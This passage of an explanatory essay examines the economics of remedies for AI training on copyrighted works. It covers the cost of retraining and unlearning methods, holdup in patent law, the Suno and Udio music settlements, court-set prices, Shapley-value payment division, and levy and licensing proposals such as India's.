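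Retraining costs much less than developing the model did. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about $500 million of it on the final training runs of models it released. Final runs took 22.6% of the $141 million spent by MiniMax and 12.3% of the $216 million spent by Z.ai, two Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A developer that has to retrain without some data already knows which methods work, so it mostly repeats the final run.

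A developer that retrains a model also has to wait for the new one. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects training times to reach about nine months around 2027 and then level off, because improving chips and methods make longer runs wasteful. OpenAI told the Munich court that training a new model took six months. A developer cannot use the same chips for its next model while it retrains the old one. If a court has ordered the old model offline, the lost sales could easily exceed the cost of computing.

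Small models cost much less to retrain. Shi and colleagues trained FlexOlmo's public model on 512 Nvidia H100 chips for three days, or about 37,000 chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip, that comes to between $55,000 and $111,000, which a university could afford to spend again after a complaint.

For a leading model, the cost per work depends on how many works the developer removes at once. If retraining costs $300 million, leaving out the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $620 a book, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay for each. Leaving out one photographer's pictures would cost the same $300 million. A developer could save money by handling requests in batches, or by leaving the works out of a new model it already planned to train. Owners would then have to wait while the old model stayed in use.

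### The methods compared

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs | How anyone could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The listed files had no influence on the new weights. Other copies may have had some | Hundreds of millions of dollars and several months for a leading model, or around $100,000 for a small one | An auditor checks the new dataset and the training logs. The weights alone prove nothing |
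| Sharded training (SISA) | The same as retraining, if the developer used it from the start and owners' requests do not depend on the model's behaviour | Accuracy losses from under 2 to over 19 points in tests, many saved copies, and several models to run for each answer | An auditor checks which shard held each file and the log of the partial retraining |
| Separable modules (FlexOlmo) | Data used only in a deleted module has no further influence | About 4 points against an unrestricted model with twice the computation, and 2.5 times the running cost with three modules | An auditor confirms that the module is gone and searches the public data for stray copies |
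| Reserved weights | No formal guarantee, but tolerates some labelling mistakes | Planning before training, and some loss of other abilities | Tests of what the model can still do after the developer disables the weights |
| Gradient ascent and NPO | None. Recitation usually falls | Little computation, but 17% to 100% of related knowledge in the MUSE tests | Prompts and statistical tests, which can expose a failure but cannot prove success |
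| Editing representations (RMU) | None | Little computation, and some risk to related knowledge | The same tests, plus attempts at recovery by people with access to the weights |
| Subtracting predictions | None. The original weights remain | A second model to store and run | Prompts to the finished product. Inspecting the weights would show that they had not changed |
| Output filters | None about the weights | Little computation, but the developer has to keep reference material, and filters block some lawful uses | Anyone can try to get past the filter. On a downloaded model, the user can simply remove it |

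## Does the power to stop a finished model give one claimant too much leverage?

Before training a model, a developer can turn down an owner who asks too much for a work and train on something else. Once the model is finished, refusing may mean retraining it or taking it off sale. An owner who can get an injunction against the finished model can therefore charge for the developer's sunk costs as well as for the work. Economists call this holdup, and unlike holdout, it requires only one owner.

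Most of the evidence comes from patents, where economists have argued about holdup for about twenty years. The best test in AI so far is a set of settlements between record companies and two music generators, Udio and Suno.

### The price before and after training

Suppose a book adds $10,000 to the value of a model, and its publisher would lose $2,000 in sales if the developer trained on it. Before training, any price between those figures leaves both sides better off. If they bargain equally well, they settle on $6,000.

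Now suppose the developer trains without asking, and a court forbids it to offer any model trained on the book. The developer can remove the book's influence from the model, retrain without the book for $100 million, or withdraw the product. It will pay the publisher anything up to the cost of the cheapest option:

L ≤ P ≤ the smallest of (V + R), (V + T) and W

P is the price of a settlement, L is the owner's loss, and V is the value the work adds to the model. R is the cost of removing the work, T is the cost of retraining, and W is the profit the developer would lose by withdrawing the product. A developer that removes the work also gives up V. Before training there is nothing to remove, so R is zero and the most the developer will pay is V.

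| Situation | Most the developer would pay | Price if they split the gain evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| After training, with retraining the cheapest option | $100,010,000 | About $50 million |
| After training, for a small product with only $1 million of profit left to earn | $1 million | $501,000 |
| After training, if the developer can remove the book for $5,000 | $15,000 | $8,500 |
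| After training, if the order covers only future models | $10,000 | $6,000 |

In the second row, the publisher gets $50 million for a book worth $10,000 to the developer. If both sides think the publisher has a one in ten chance of getting an order to stop the model, the developer should be willing to pay about $5 million even before trial, plus something to avoid legal costs.

The fourth row might describe a model with separable parts, like FlexOlmo, or a court that accepts an approximate unlearning method. A judge who decides what counts as removing a work therefore also decides how much its owner can charge. The last row resembles the order music publishers sought against Anthropic, which would have let the company keep its existing models. Delaying an order has a similar effect. If a court lets a developer keep selling the old model until a planned replacement is ready, leaving the book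 out of the replacement costs little more than finding the copies.

The total can grow quickly when owners claim one after another. Ten publishers who each won an order after the previous one had settled could collect about $50 million apiece, or $500 million. If all ten had claimed at once, they could have collected at most about $100.1 million in total, because the developer could have retrained once without any of their books. A developer that expects many successive claims may do better to retrain early, using only material it has permission for.

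### Phones, patents and BlackBerry

Manufacturers complained about this kind of leverage in patent disputes long before AI developers did in disputes over books. A phone may use thousands of patented ideas, and its maker can infringe a patent without knowing it exists. Justice Kennedy addressed the problem in his separate opinion in *eBay*, which three other justices joined. The digital rights group EFF quotes him as writing that, for firms that use patents mainly to obtain licensing fees, an injunction can be "a bargaining tool to charge exorbitant fees". He thought damages might well be enough when the invention is only a small component of a product and the owner threatens an injunction just to gain "undue leverage in negotiations".

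Lemley and Shapiro (2007) estimated how large the leverage could be in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*. In one example, a product earns its maker $10 a unit, and a patented feature accounts for $1 of that. Redesigning the product without the feature would cost 20 cents a unit, and the maker would lose a tenth of its sales while an injunction kept the product off the market. If the patent owner has a 40% chance of winning in court, their benchmark for a fair royalty is 20 cents, which is half the feature's value multiplied by 40%. The threat of an injunction raises the royalty by 110%, to 42 cents. Most of the increase comes from the threat of losing sales of the rest of the product.

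An owner can even charge for a feature that is no better than a free alternative. If the maker could have used that alternative from the start, Lemley and Shapiro put the royalty at 24 cents, all of it due to holdup.

The leverage over an AI developer could be far greater. Redesigning the product in their example costs a fifth of what the feature is worth, while retraining the model in the example above costs 10,000 times what the book is worth.

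They also described royalty stacking, in which a maker owes fees to many patent owners at once. Suppose a product sells for $40, costs $10 to make and uses ten patents, each adding $1 of value. The maker will keep selling it as long as the fees total less than $30, so each owner could in theory get $3, or fifteen times the 20-cent benchmark. Each fee the maker pays reduces the profit that the next owner can threaten, which limits the total somewhat. But a firm that expects to lose most of its margin this way may never develop the product.

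Lemley and Shapiro's best-known real case is BlackBerry, a wireless email service. A court had awarded a patent owner about $33.5 million in damages, but BlackBerry's maker settled for $612.5 million in March 2006 to avoid a shutdown. The settlement also covered future years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Lemley and Shapiro doubted that ordinary royalties for those years would have come close to making up the difference. The Supreme Court decided *eBay* two months later.

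They proposed that a judge should compare the cost of redesign with the value of the patented feature. If the cost is relatively high, the judge should refuse a permanent injunction and set a royalty instead. Otherwise, the judge could grant the injunction but delay it to give the maker time to redesign. Under this test, a judge should clearly refuse an injunction that would require retraining a leading model to remove one book.

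However, they limited the proposal in ways that matter a great deal for AI. It doesn't apply to owners who lose significant profits to the infringer, and it protects only defendants who developed the technology independently. AI developers copied the works. On its authors' own terms, then, the leading argument against patent injunctions gives little help to a company that downloaded a publisher's archive. It helps more with a paragraph that someone had pasted into a forum, which a developer may have collected without knowing whose it was. (Apple, Intel, Microsoft and three other technology companies paid for the research. Microsoft is now a defendant in the New York Times case.)

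### How often judges granted injunctions after eBay

Holdup requires a believable threat of an injunction, so it matters how often American judges grant them. Seaman's *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (2016) covers 218 decisions from May 2006 to December 2013 in which a patent owner had won its case and the infringer opposed an injunction. Judges granted 72.5% of the requests, compared with about 95% before *eBay*, and the rate varied greatly by type of patent owner.

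| Type of case | Decisions | Injunction granted |
|---|---|---|
| Owner competes with the infringer | 179 | 84% |
| Owner does not compete | 39 | 21% |
| Patent assertion entity (a firm that mainly sues over patents or licenses them) | 25 | 16% |
| Any other owner | 193 | 80% |
| Drug patents | 25 | 92% |
| Software patents | 36 | 53% |

When judges explained why the harm was irreparable, they cited lost market share in 80% of cases and damage to goodwill or reputation in 43%. Competition was the strongest predictor of an injunction, even after Seaman controlled for the technology and the court. The next strongest was whether the patent covered a "small component" of the product. The odds of an injunction were at least 94% lower for these patents, with other factors held constant. A willingness to license made no clear difference.

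These two predictors, whether the owner competes with the defendant and how much of the product its right covers, conflict for much of the training data in dispute. A newspaper can argue that it competes with chatbots for readers, but its archive is a small part of what a general language model learned from. Seaman found several cases in which judges refused a competitor an injunction because its patent covered only a small component. A record label suing a music generator has a stronger case because it competes with the product and its catalogue may be a large share of the training data. A collecting society that only sells licences looks more like the patent owners who didn't compete with the infringer, who got an injunction 21% of the time.

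The figures show how credible the threat is in court, but not how much owners gain from it. Patent assertion entities may have filed almost half of all patent suits, yet they account for only 12% of these decisions, partly because so many of their suits settle. Any holdup would occur in those settlements, which are usually secret. Acri's *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases* studied patent suits from 2000 to 2023 and found that *eBay* significantly reduced both the number of injunctions owners requested and the number judges granted, and owners who expect a refusal have less bargaining power.

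American judges, in other words, already have a way to limit holdup. Holdup is more likely in Germany, where injunctions are easier to get.

### Developers who could have asked

The phone maker in the patent example infringed by accident, but a developer that scrapes a newspaper's website knows that somebody owns the articles and could have offered to buy a licence before training. Its later exposure to an injunction results from its own decision to train first, so it is odd for the developer to complain about the cost of retraining.

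Lemley and Shapiro answered a version of this objection by arguing that early negotiation does little good when a patent is weak. A maker that designs around a weak patent gives up the feature for certain, even though a court might have struck the patent down, so it ends up paying as if the patent were valid.

The same is true of training, since American courts haven't settled when it is fair use, but the sums are small. If there were an even chance that no licence was necessary, a fair price for the book by their standard would be about $3,000, and a developer that asked first might pay $6,000, which is still far less than $50 million. Asking first removes nearly all of the holdup in the AI case, so the objection is stronger for training data than it was for patents.

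The case for an injunction is strongest for owners who are easy to find, such as record labels and newspapers, and weak for the author of an anonymous post. A developer might also have honestly and reasonably believed that training was lawful. Judges could take this into account, though they don't seem to have done so consistently in the patent cases. Seaman found no statistically significant link between wilful infringement and the chance of an injunction.

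Even if the developer was careless, that doesn't justify giving one publisher $50 million. That figure depends on the cost of the model, and a publisher that suffered twice as much harm would get almost exactly the same amount.

### Prices in industries full of patents

If holdup seriously harmed industry, the effect should be visible in prices. Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Patent Holdup*, looked for it in industries that rely on standard-essential patents. A company must use these patents for its products to follow a shared technical standard, such as those that let phones from different makers connect to the same network. Holdup should be worst in these industries because no company can design around the patents without leaving the standard.

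Galetovic and colleagues tested two predictions of the patent holdup theory in industries that rely on patents essential to a technical standard. Quality-adjusted prices should fall more slowly in these industries than in similar ones, and innovation should speed up after court decisions that weaken the patent owners. They found no support for either prediction, and quality-adjusted prices fell faster in these industries than anywhere else in the American economy.

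This is good evidence that holdup doesn't cripple whole industries, but weaker evidence that it doesn't happen, because prices might have fallen even faster without it and a comparison between industries can't show what any one owner charged. Owners of standard-essential patents have also usually promised to license them on reasonable terms, while newspapers have made no such promise. Galetovic and colleagues disclose that the Hoover Institution's working group on intellectual property supported the research.

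Galetovic and Haber (2017), in *The Fallacies of Patent-Holdup Theory*, also objected that the theory confuses holdup with ordinary monopoly power. In holdup, an owner takes part of the return on an investment the other side has already made, whereas monopoly power lets an owner charge a high price at any time. If a record company would have demanded a high price before an AI model was trained, its high price afterwards isn't holdup. Replacing injunctions with damages would then be a way of controlling monopoly prices, which needs a separate justification.

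### Developers who underpay

Taking away injunctions gives leverage to the developer. Suppose a court would award the publisher $6,000, the price the two would have agreed on before training, but suing would cost the publisher $50,000. The developer can offer $500, or nothing, and wait. Patent lawyers sometimes call this reverse holdup. According to a survey that Seaman cites, the median cost of an American patent suit with more than $25 million at stake was above $5 million. Seaman also quotes the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who warned that *eBay* risked "systematic under-compensation".

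In *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement*, a reply to Lemley and Shapiro, J. Gregory Sidak made the related objection that weaker injunctions give users a free option. Suppose a developer's product has an even chance of succeeding. If the developer buys a licence for $6,000 at the start, it pays that amount either way. If it trains first and pays only when the product makes enough money to be worth suing over, its expected payment is $3,000. The publisher bears half the risk without compensation. Thomson Reuters is in roughly this position, since Ross Intelligence closed before any court could order it to pay.

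Sidak also accused Lemley and Shapiro of rigging their model by giving all the bargaining power to the patent owner. This seems wrong, at least about the published article. Its examples split the gains evenly, and the percentage overcharge is the same however the two sides divide the gains.

Another reply, *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties*, argues that royalties tend to be at or below the best level for society, partly because juries measure damages inaccurately. In *Reply*, Lemley and Shapiro (2007) answered a different critic by saying that holdup itself distorts the market for inventions and that damages that compensate owners for their losses are sensible policy. That policy depends on courts getting the amount right and on owners being able to afford to sue.

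In American copyright law, statutory damages can make it worth suing over works of low value, but they can also give owners a great deal of leverage. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,100 a book even though its models were under no threat of an injunction. An owner can therefore sometimes get more than a work was worth to the developer without having the power to stop a model.

### What Udio and Suno agreed to

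The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Udio and Suno in 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner the following month. Udio and Universal planned a new service that would let fans customise and share music only inside the platform, according to The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes*.

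Suno settled with Warner in November 2025. Particle's *Warner Music Settles Suno Lawsuit, Strikes Licensing Deal for AI Music* lists the main terms:

- Suno would release licensed models in 2026 and withdraw its existing ones.
- Only paying users could download songs, up to a monthly limit.
- Artists could choose whether to let Suno's users work with their names, voices, likenesses and compositions.
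- Suno would buy Songkick, Warner's concert listings service.

Suno carried out the central promise on 9 September 2026, when it released its new v6 family of models. It retired its earlier models the same day, according to its product chief, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* reports that the company trained v6 on licensed recordings and data from its own users, not on the old data.

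Outsiders can't check much of this. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, notes that Suno has not disclosed which catalogues it used or how much music they contained. Warner and BMG, a smaller music company that also signed, say artists will be paid but not how much.

### Holdup or an ordinary licence?

Some of this fits the holdup story. Warner made its deal after Suno had become a large business with a lot to lose. Warner's chief executive, quoted by LexisNexis, said the company had seized its opportunity with Suno "rapidly scaling, both in users and monetization". Suno gave up working models and accepted limits on its own product. Settling with Warner didn't protect Suno from other owners, and the Munich court ruled against it in GEMA's case eight months later.

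But an owner who only wants money has no reason to insist on retraining. In the book example, the publisher threatens the developer with a $100 million bill so that the developer will pay $50 million to avoid it. If Warner had been doing the same, Suno would probably have kept its old models and paid heavily for them. Warner instead got the models withdrawn, which suggests it wanted them gone, perhaps because their songs competed with its own. Suno also had its own reason to replace them, because Universal and Sony were still suing over the same training.

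The withdrawal may not have cost Suno very much either. The old models stayed on sale for about ten months, and a company in this business would have wanted to build the new version that replaced them anyway. This is close to an injunction with a long delay, which largely removes the holdup. Investors don't seem to have thought the labels had taken most of the company's value. KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* reports that Suno had recently raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion.

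The later deals look like ordinary licensing. BMG signed in August 2026, as Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* reports, and the distributor Believe signed the day before the new models' launch. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that music from both was then being added to the models. Suno could have left their catalogues out, so neither company could threaten to stop a finished model.

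The Warner settlement looks more like a licence negotiated late than like holdup, but nobody can be sure without knowing the price. Its limits on downloads may protect Warner from a flood of competing songs, a real loss that would be hard to measure in damages. But they also let an established record company decide how a new rival's product works, a power that damages alone would not have given it, and Suno's users had no say.

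The Munich judgment against OpenAI is closer to the textbook case. The nine songs at issue are a tiny part of GPT-4's training data, but the order covers the models themselves. The withdrawal of ChatGPT from Germany that OpenAI fears is the W in the formula. However, GEMA licenses a large repertoire, and a settlement would presumably cover far more than nine songs, so even a very large payment might be reasonable per song.

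Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and v6 contains none of their data, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). If that is right, a ban on the retired models would now stop nothing, leaving the two companies mainly with a claim for money. Axios reports, however, that Suno built v6 partly on technical lessons and knowledge of users' preferences gained from its earlier models. Universal and Sony could argue that v6 therefore still benefits from their recordings. If a court agreed, they might regain much of the leverage they lost when Suno retrained.

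## Can a court or an agency set the right price?

An owner who cannot stop developers from training on a work has to accept a price that someone else sets. A judge may set it after a lawsuit, or an agency may set it in advance for everyone. If the price is too low, developers will use works that are worth more to their owners than to them, and if it is too high, they will leave out works worth using. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, the price only has to be right on average, not for every owner, but training data may not meet those conditions. Lawyers also disagree about what the price should measure.

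### Right on average

Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, asked why the law usually relies on damages for pollution and car accidents but on property rules to stop people from taking each other's possessions. They showed that liability rules control some important harms better than property rules, even when a court has limited information about the harm.

A price works in these cases because it lets the developer act on what it knows about its own gain. Suppose a developer wants to train on a million blogs and can't negotiate with that many owners. Each owner would lose 20 cents, 60 cents or a dollar, all equally likely, and a court cannot tell which. The developer would gain 40 or 90 cents from each blog, also equally likely, and only the developer knows which.

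| Rule | When the developer trains | Average net gain per blog |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Never | 0 |
| Free use | Always | 5 cents |
| Damages of 60 cents, the average loss | When it would gain 90 cents | 15 cents |
| Damages of 30 cents | Always | 5 cents |
| Damages of 95 cents | Never | 0 |
| Damages equal to each owner's true loss | When its gain exceeds that loss | 20 cents |

At 60 cents, the court has the wrong figure for two owners out of three, but society still gets three-quarters of what a perfectly informed court could achieve. Any price between 40 and 90 cents would lead to the same decisions about training, so setting it at 50 instead of 60 would only shift some money from the owners to the developer.

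This works only if the developer's gain has little to do with the owner's loss. Suppose instead that the developer always gains 10 cents less than the owner loses, because the blogs that improve a chatbot most are also the ones whose readers stop visiting. No training is then worthwhile. But at a price of 60 cents, the developer trains on every blog whose owner loses a dollar, since it gains 90 cents from each. An injunction would have prevented these uses, each of which destroys 10 cents of value and leaves the owner 40 cents worse off.

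Possessions raise the same difficulty, because if anyone could take a painting by paying the price of an average one, the best paintings would go first. Original reporting is probably more like the paintings than like pollution, since the articles that make a chatbot useful are often the ones readers would have paid for. A court could reduce the problem by setting different prices for news, novels and forum posts, but it would need to know more about each.

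### Losses that a court leaves out

Some owners care about control more than money. A novelist may be unwilling to let a machine imitate her for any fee that a developer would pay, and a court that awards her the usual fee gives her nothing for losing that choice. It is hard to know how common such owners are. Many websites block AI bots, but a publisher may do so because it objects to AI or because it wants a better offer.

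The law already overrides this preference in some cases. In the United States, once a song has come out on record, anyone may record a cover for a statutory fee without the songwriter's permission. But a cover credits the songwriter and may send listeners to the original, while a chatbot usually does neither.

Another objection is that a court's errors may not cancel out. An owner has to prove its loss, and a judge will tend to count any unproven loss as zero. If judges routinely missed half of the loss in the example with a million blogs, damages would be 30 cents and the developer would train on everything, just as it would under free use. American statutory damages, by contrast, are too high for works of little value.

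Politics can also keep a price wrong for a long time, as Merges warned. The American statutory fee for recording a song stayed at two cents from 1909 to 1978, while consumer prices rose about sevenfold. Whoever sets a fee for AI training will hear from a few very rich developers and some well-organised record companies and publishers, but probably not from many bloggers.

### Lost sales, licence fees and profits

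In the archive example from the start, damages for lost sales would be 60, a licence might have cost 80, and an award of the developer's whole gain would be 100. German law lets a copyright owner choose among these measures. Each is hard to calculate for AI training.

**Lost sales.** There is evidence that AI products take readers away from the sources they draw on. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that the programming site Stack Overflow lost much of its traffic after chatbots arrived, and a field experiment showing that Google's AI Overviews diverted readers from the publishers they summarised. But an owner has to show that copying its own work caused the loss. If a developer had left Stack Overflow out of its training data, its chatbot would still have learned a lot of programming from manuals and public code, and many users would still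 have switched. A judge could therefore find little loss in each owner's case, even though training on all of their work together had cost them a great deal. The Overviews experiment does not measure harm from training, because it tests summaries of pages that Google fetches.

A court can base damages on a hypothetical licence fee, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed on before training. Setting the date before training keeps the cost of retraining out of the price. The court could start from figures such as the $5,000 a title that HarperCollins received. The roughly $3,100 a book in the Anthropic settlement is a worse guide, because that money was for piracy. The method can also be circular, because developers will not pay much more for a licence than they expect a court to award. If judges base awards on licence prices, low prices can lead to low awards, which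 keep prices low. Judge Lee's question in the lyrics case, whether owners have any right to a licensing market, adds to the doubt about this method.

**The developer's gain.** Disgorgement works fairly well when someone sells copies of one book, but a model's revenue also comes from chips, engineers and millions of other works. A developer that has never made a profit might owe nothing. In the archive example, the whole gain of 100 is what the developer would lose by leaving out this one archive. If two archives carried the same news, the loss from leaving out either one could be tiny, because the other could replace it.

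### Unjust enrichment

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan argue in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* that copyright offers courts a choice between injunctions with very large damages and no payment at all. They propose instead to use the law of unjust enrichment, which makes people pay for some benefits they received without agreeing to a price.

Their main example is a doctor who treats a stranger who has fainted in the street. The stranger did nothing wrong and never agreed to pay, but he owes the doctor her normal fee because professionals do not usually work for free. He owes that fee even if the treatment fails, and no more than that if it saves his life. By contrast, a homeowner whose security cameras also protect his neighbours cannot charge them, because he chose to install the cameras without asking for payment.

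Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think authors are more like the doctor. Most authors published before AI training was foreseeable, so they never agreed to give their work away for it. Developers would therefore owe a fair price, which a court would estimate by imagining the contract the two sides would have made. Authors could not get an injunction or take the developer's profits. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reserve the taking of profits for wrongdoers and think it would make AI prohibitively expensive.

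Courts would not have to trace how much each work affected the model, just as the doctor does not have to prove that she saved the patient. They would award payment mostly to professionals, because in this view someone who wrote a personal blog for pleasure has probably waived it. That would greatly reduce the number of claims, but the people who wrote much of the web would get nothing.

The doctor's fee is easy to set because thousands of patients pay doctors every day, but training has no comparable going rate. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan admit that estimating a price for it is highly speculative. They add that the price must be low enough for developers to continue, since otherwise no developer would have agreed to it. Authors therefore can't receive more than the developer can afford, even if they lose more than that.

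The proposal also depends on the disputed view that federal copyright law leaves room for unjust enrichment claims over AI training. Unjust enrichment is a state claim, and American federal law overrides state claims that duplicate copyright. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reply that training is separate from collecting the dataset and does not itself involve copying. But the U.S. Copyright Office says that training does involve copying, which makes the separation hard to maintain.

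### Dividing money by contribution

If owners are to share a pool of money, somebody has to decide how much each work contributed. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Each owner's share is the amount they add to the gain when owners join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

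Suppose newspapers A and B cover much the same news and C publishes medical textbooks. A model trained on either newspaper alone would earn 60, and one trained on the textbooks alone would earn 30. A model trained on both newspapers would earn 70, one trained on either newspaper and the textbooks would earn 90, and one trained on all three would earn 100.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
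|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 30 |

The averages add up to exactly 100. Paying each owner what the model would lose without its work would pay out only 50, because each newspaper partly substitutes for the other. Paying each owner what its work would earn alone would cost 150, more than the model makes.

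The shares change if the developer also counts as a participant, which seems fair because the archives earn nothing without a model. The same formula then gives the developer 58.3, each newspaper 13.3 and the textbooks 15. Including the developer cuts the owners' total from 100 to about 42, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether to include it. The formula also gives equal shares to identical contributions, so if B were a pirate site that had reposted all of A's articles, it would get as much as A unless somebody checked who owned them.

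Wang and colleagues measure each source's contribution to an output by comparing how probable that output is under models trained on different combinations of sources. This requires a separate model for each combination, so the number of models rises from seven with three owners to more than a million with 20. Training them all would cost about $58 billion at $55,000 each, the low estimate for retraining a small model such as FlexOlmo's. Sampling only some of the combinations reduces the cost, as would a model with removable modules, which a developer could switch off instead of retraining.

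Researchers can also estimate a work's influence from a single finished model by calculating how the model's weights would have shifted if the work had counted slightly less in training. For a large model, this means handling billions of numbers for every work, and it relies on approximations that work much better for small, simple models.

Even full retraining gives noisy estimates of influence. Suppose a model's score on a test varies by about 1% between runs on the same data, and one newspaper's archive raises it by 0.01%. Measuring that effect with a standard error of half its size would take about 80,000 training runs with the archive and 80,000 without it. Influence might work for dividing money among a few large catalogues. For individual authors, a cruder measure such as a count of works or words would be cheaper and perhaps no less accurate.

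### Levies, learnrights and India's licence

Lawmakers could set up a payment system instead of leaving each price to a judge. In *Win-Win*, copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposed that developers should be free to train on everything and that companies should pay authors once they sell finished generative AI systems. An Indian government committee proposed a licence that owners could not refuse. Frank Pasquale earlier supported a levy but has since argued for an exclusive right to license AI training. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) calls this right a "learnright" and contrasts it with levies and compulsory licences.

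| Scheme | Who pays | On what base | Who collects | May owners refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senftleben's levy | Providers of finished generative AI systems | What the systems produce for the market | Collecting societies | No |
| Learnright | Developers, before training | Negotiated fees, larger for larger companies | A clearinghouse or competing brokers | Yes, if they have opted in to protection |
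| India's proposed licence | Developers, after commercial launch | Royalties at rates a government committee sets | One non-profit body | No, for works developers can lawfully access |

Senftleben's levy costs little to collect because it requires no record of what went into each model. European countries have long charged similar levies on blank tapes and copying equipment. Deciding who gets the money is harder. Senftleben wants the money to soften the loss of work to AI, which would justify paying an illustrator who has lost customers to AI even if no developer copied her pictures. Such a levy is closer to a tax that supports authors than to damages.

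A learnright would be a property rule. Malone and Pasquale (2026) say in *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'* that supply and demand would set the price, through a body like the music society ASCAP or through brokers that creators choose. Auditors would check what companies trained on, which avoids the problem of measuring its influence on outputs. Whistleblowers would get rewards, and companies that broke the rules would pay well above the normal fee. Creators would have to opt in, so developers could ignore material that its creators hadn't thought worth registering.

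RightsTech points out in *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* that the learnright proposal includes no statutory text defining "learning" without restricting existing lawful activities. It considers antitrust the harder problem, if a single body offers a licence for all the major news publishers. Competing brokers would reduce that risk, but developers would have to negotiate more contracts.

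India's committee published its working paper on 8 December 2025. Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that developers would be entitled to train on all lawfully accessed works and would owe statutory royalties. According to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), the committee rejected both free exceptions and voluntary licensing. LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025) reports that publishers could not opt out material that was freely available online, and that the non-profit body would collect royalties for both members and non-members. A publisher could presumably still keep its archive behind a paywall and charge for access.

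Developers would owe royalties only once they launched a commercial product, as Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) reports. This helps start-ups and researchers, but owners share the risk that a product never launches. Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026) reports that courts could review the committee's rates. Court review would give owners some protection against a rate that politicians set and then fail to update.

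The plan has made little visible progress since. In December 2025, an official said India would probably amend its Copyright Act within three years, according to LexisNexis' *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025). The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, but in October it had gone silent and had still not prepared one, as Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported. That paper would not complete the licence anyway, because it covers whether AI-generated content can have copyright, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*.

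By contrast, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI on 24 July 2026, Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. Justice Amit Bansal held provisionally that OpenAI's training on ANI's articles fell within an exception in the Copyright Act. He also thought that nobody could afford to develop a language model if it needed licences from many sources, and that a ban would hurt millions of Indian users, many of whom pay nothing for ChatGPT.

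Under the committee's plan, though, a developer would need only one licence. For now ANI has neither an injunction nor a royalty, and OpenAI is still contesting part of the ruling. Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company denies Indian copyright law can cover training on foreign servers. If OpenAI wins that argument, India may have to tie its royalty to sales in the country, as under Senftleben's proposed levy.

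### What economic models compare

Several economists have modeled who gains and loses under different rules for training data. Some compare injunctions with damages, but others ask only whether developers should pay at all, and their results are easy to misread as evidence about remedies.

The choice of remedy matters most in the model in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans 2024). A creator decides how much to invest in the quality of its content, and a developer decides how good an AI product to build. Better content makes training cheaper. But with some probability, a user can get the creator's content from the product without paying the creator.

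Gans finds that full copyright protection is better than none if the two sides can identify each other and negotiate before training. They agree on the same amount of training either way, but the creator gets a better price when it can refuse. Because the creator invests before the negotiation, the prospect of a better price leads it to make better content. This favours an injunction for a chatbot that draws on one television series or a small set of business books.

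For a large model, Gans assumes that negotiation is impossible and that nobody knows how much a work will leak until after launch. Full protection then keeps the developer from using any of the content, because he sets the damages for infringement too high for it to risk. Free use is better than this if

γ > L² / (2(1 − L))

where γ measures how much the content lowers training costs and L is the share of profit that the average creator loses to leaks. If L is a fifth, γ needs to be above only 0.025. If L is four-fifths, γ has to be above 1.6.

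Gans then adds a third rule, under which the developer trains on everything and afterwards pays the lost profits of each creator whose harm is above a threshold. The lower the threshold, the better the result, provided the developer can afford the payments. With a threshold of zero, creators invest as much as they would under full protection, and the developer still uses all the content. In his formula, paying afterwards is then better than a ban for any positive value of γ.

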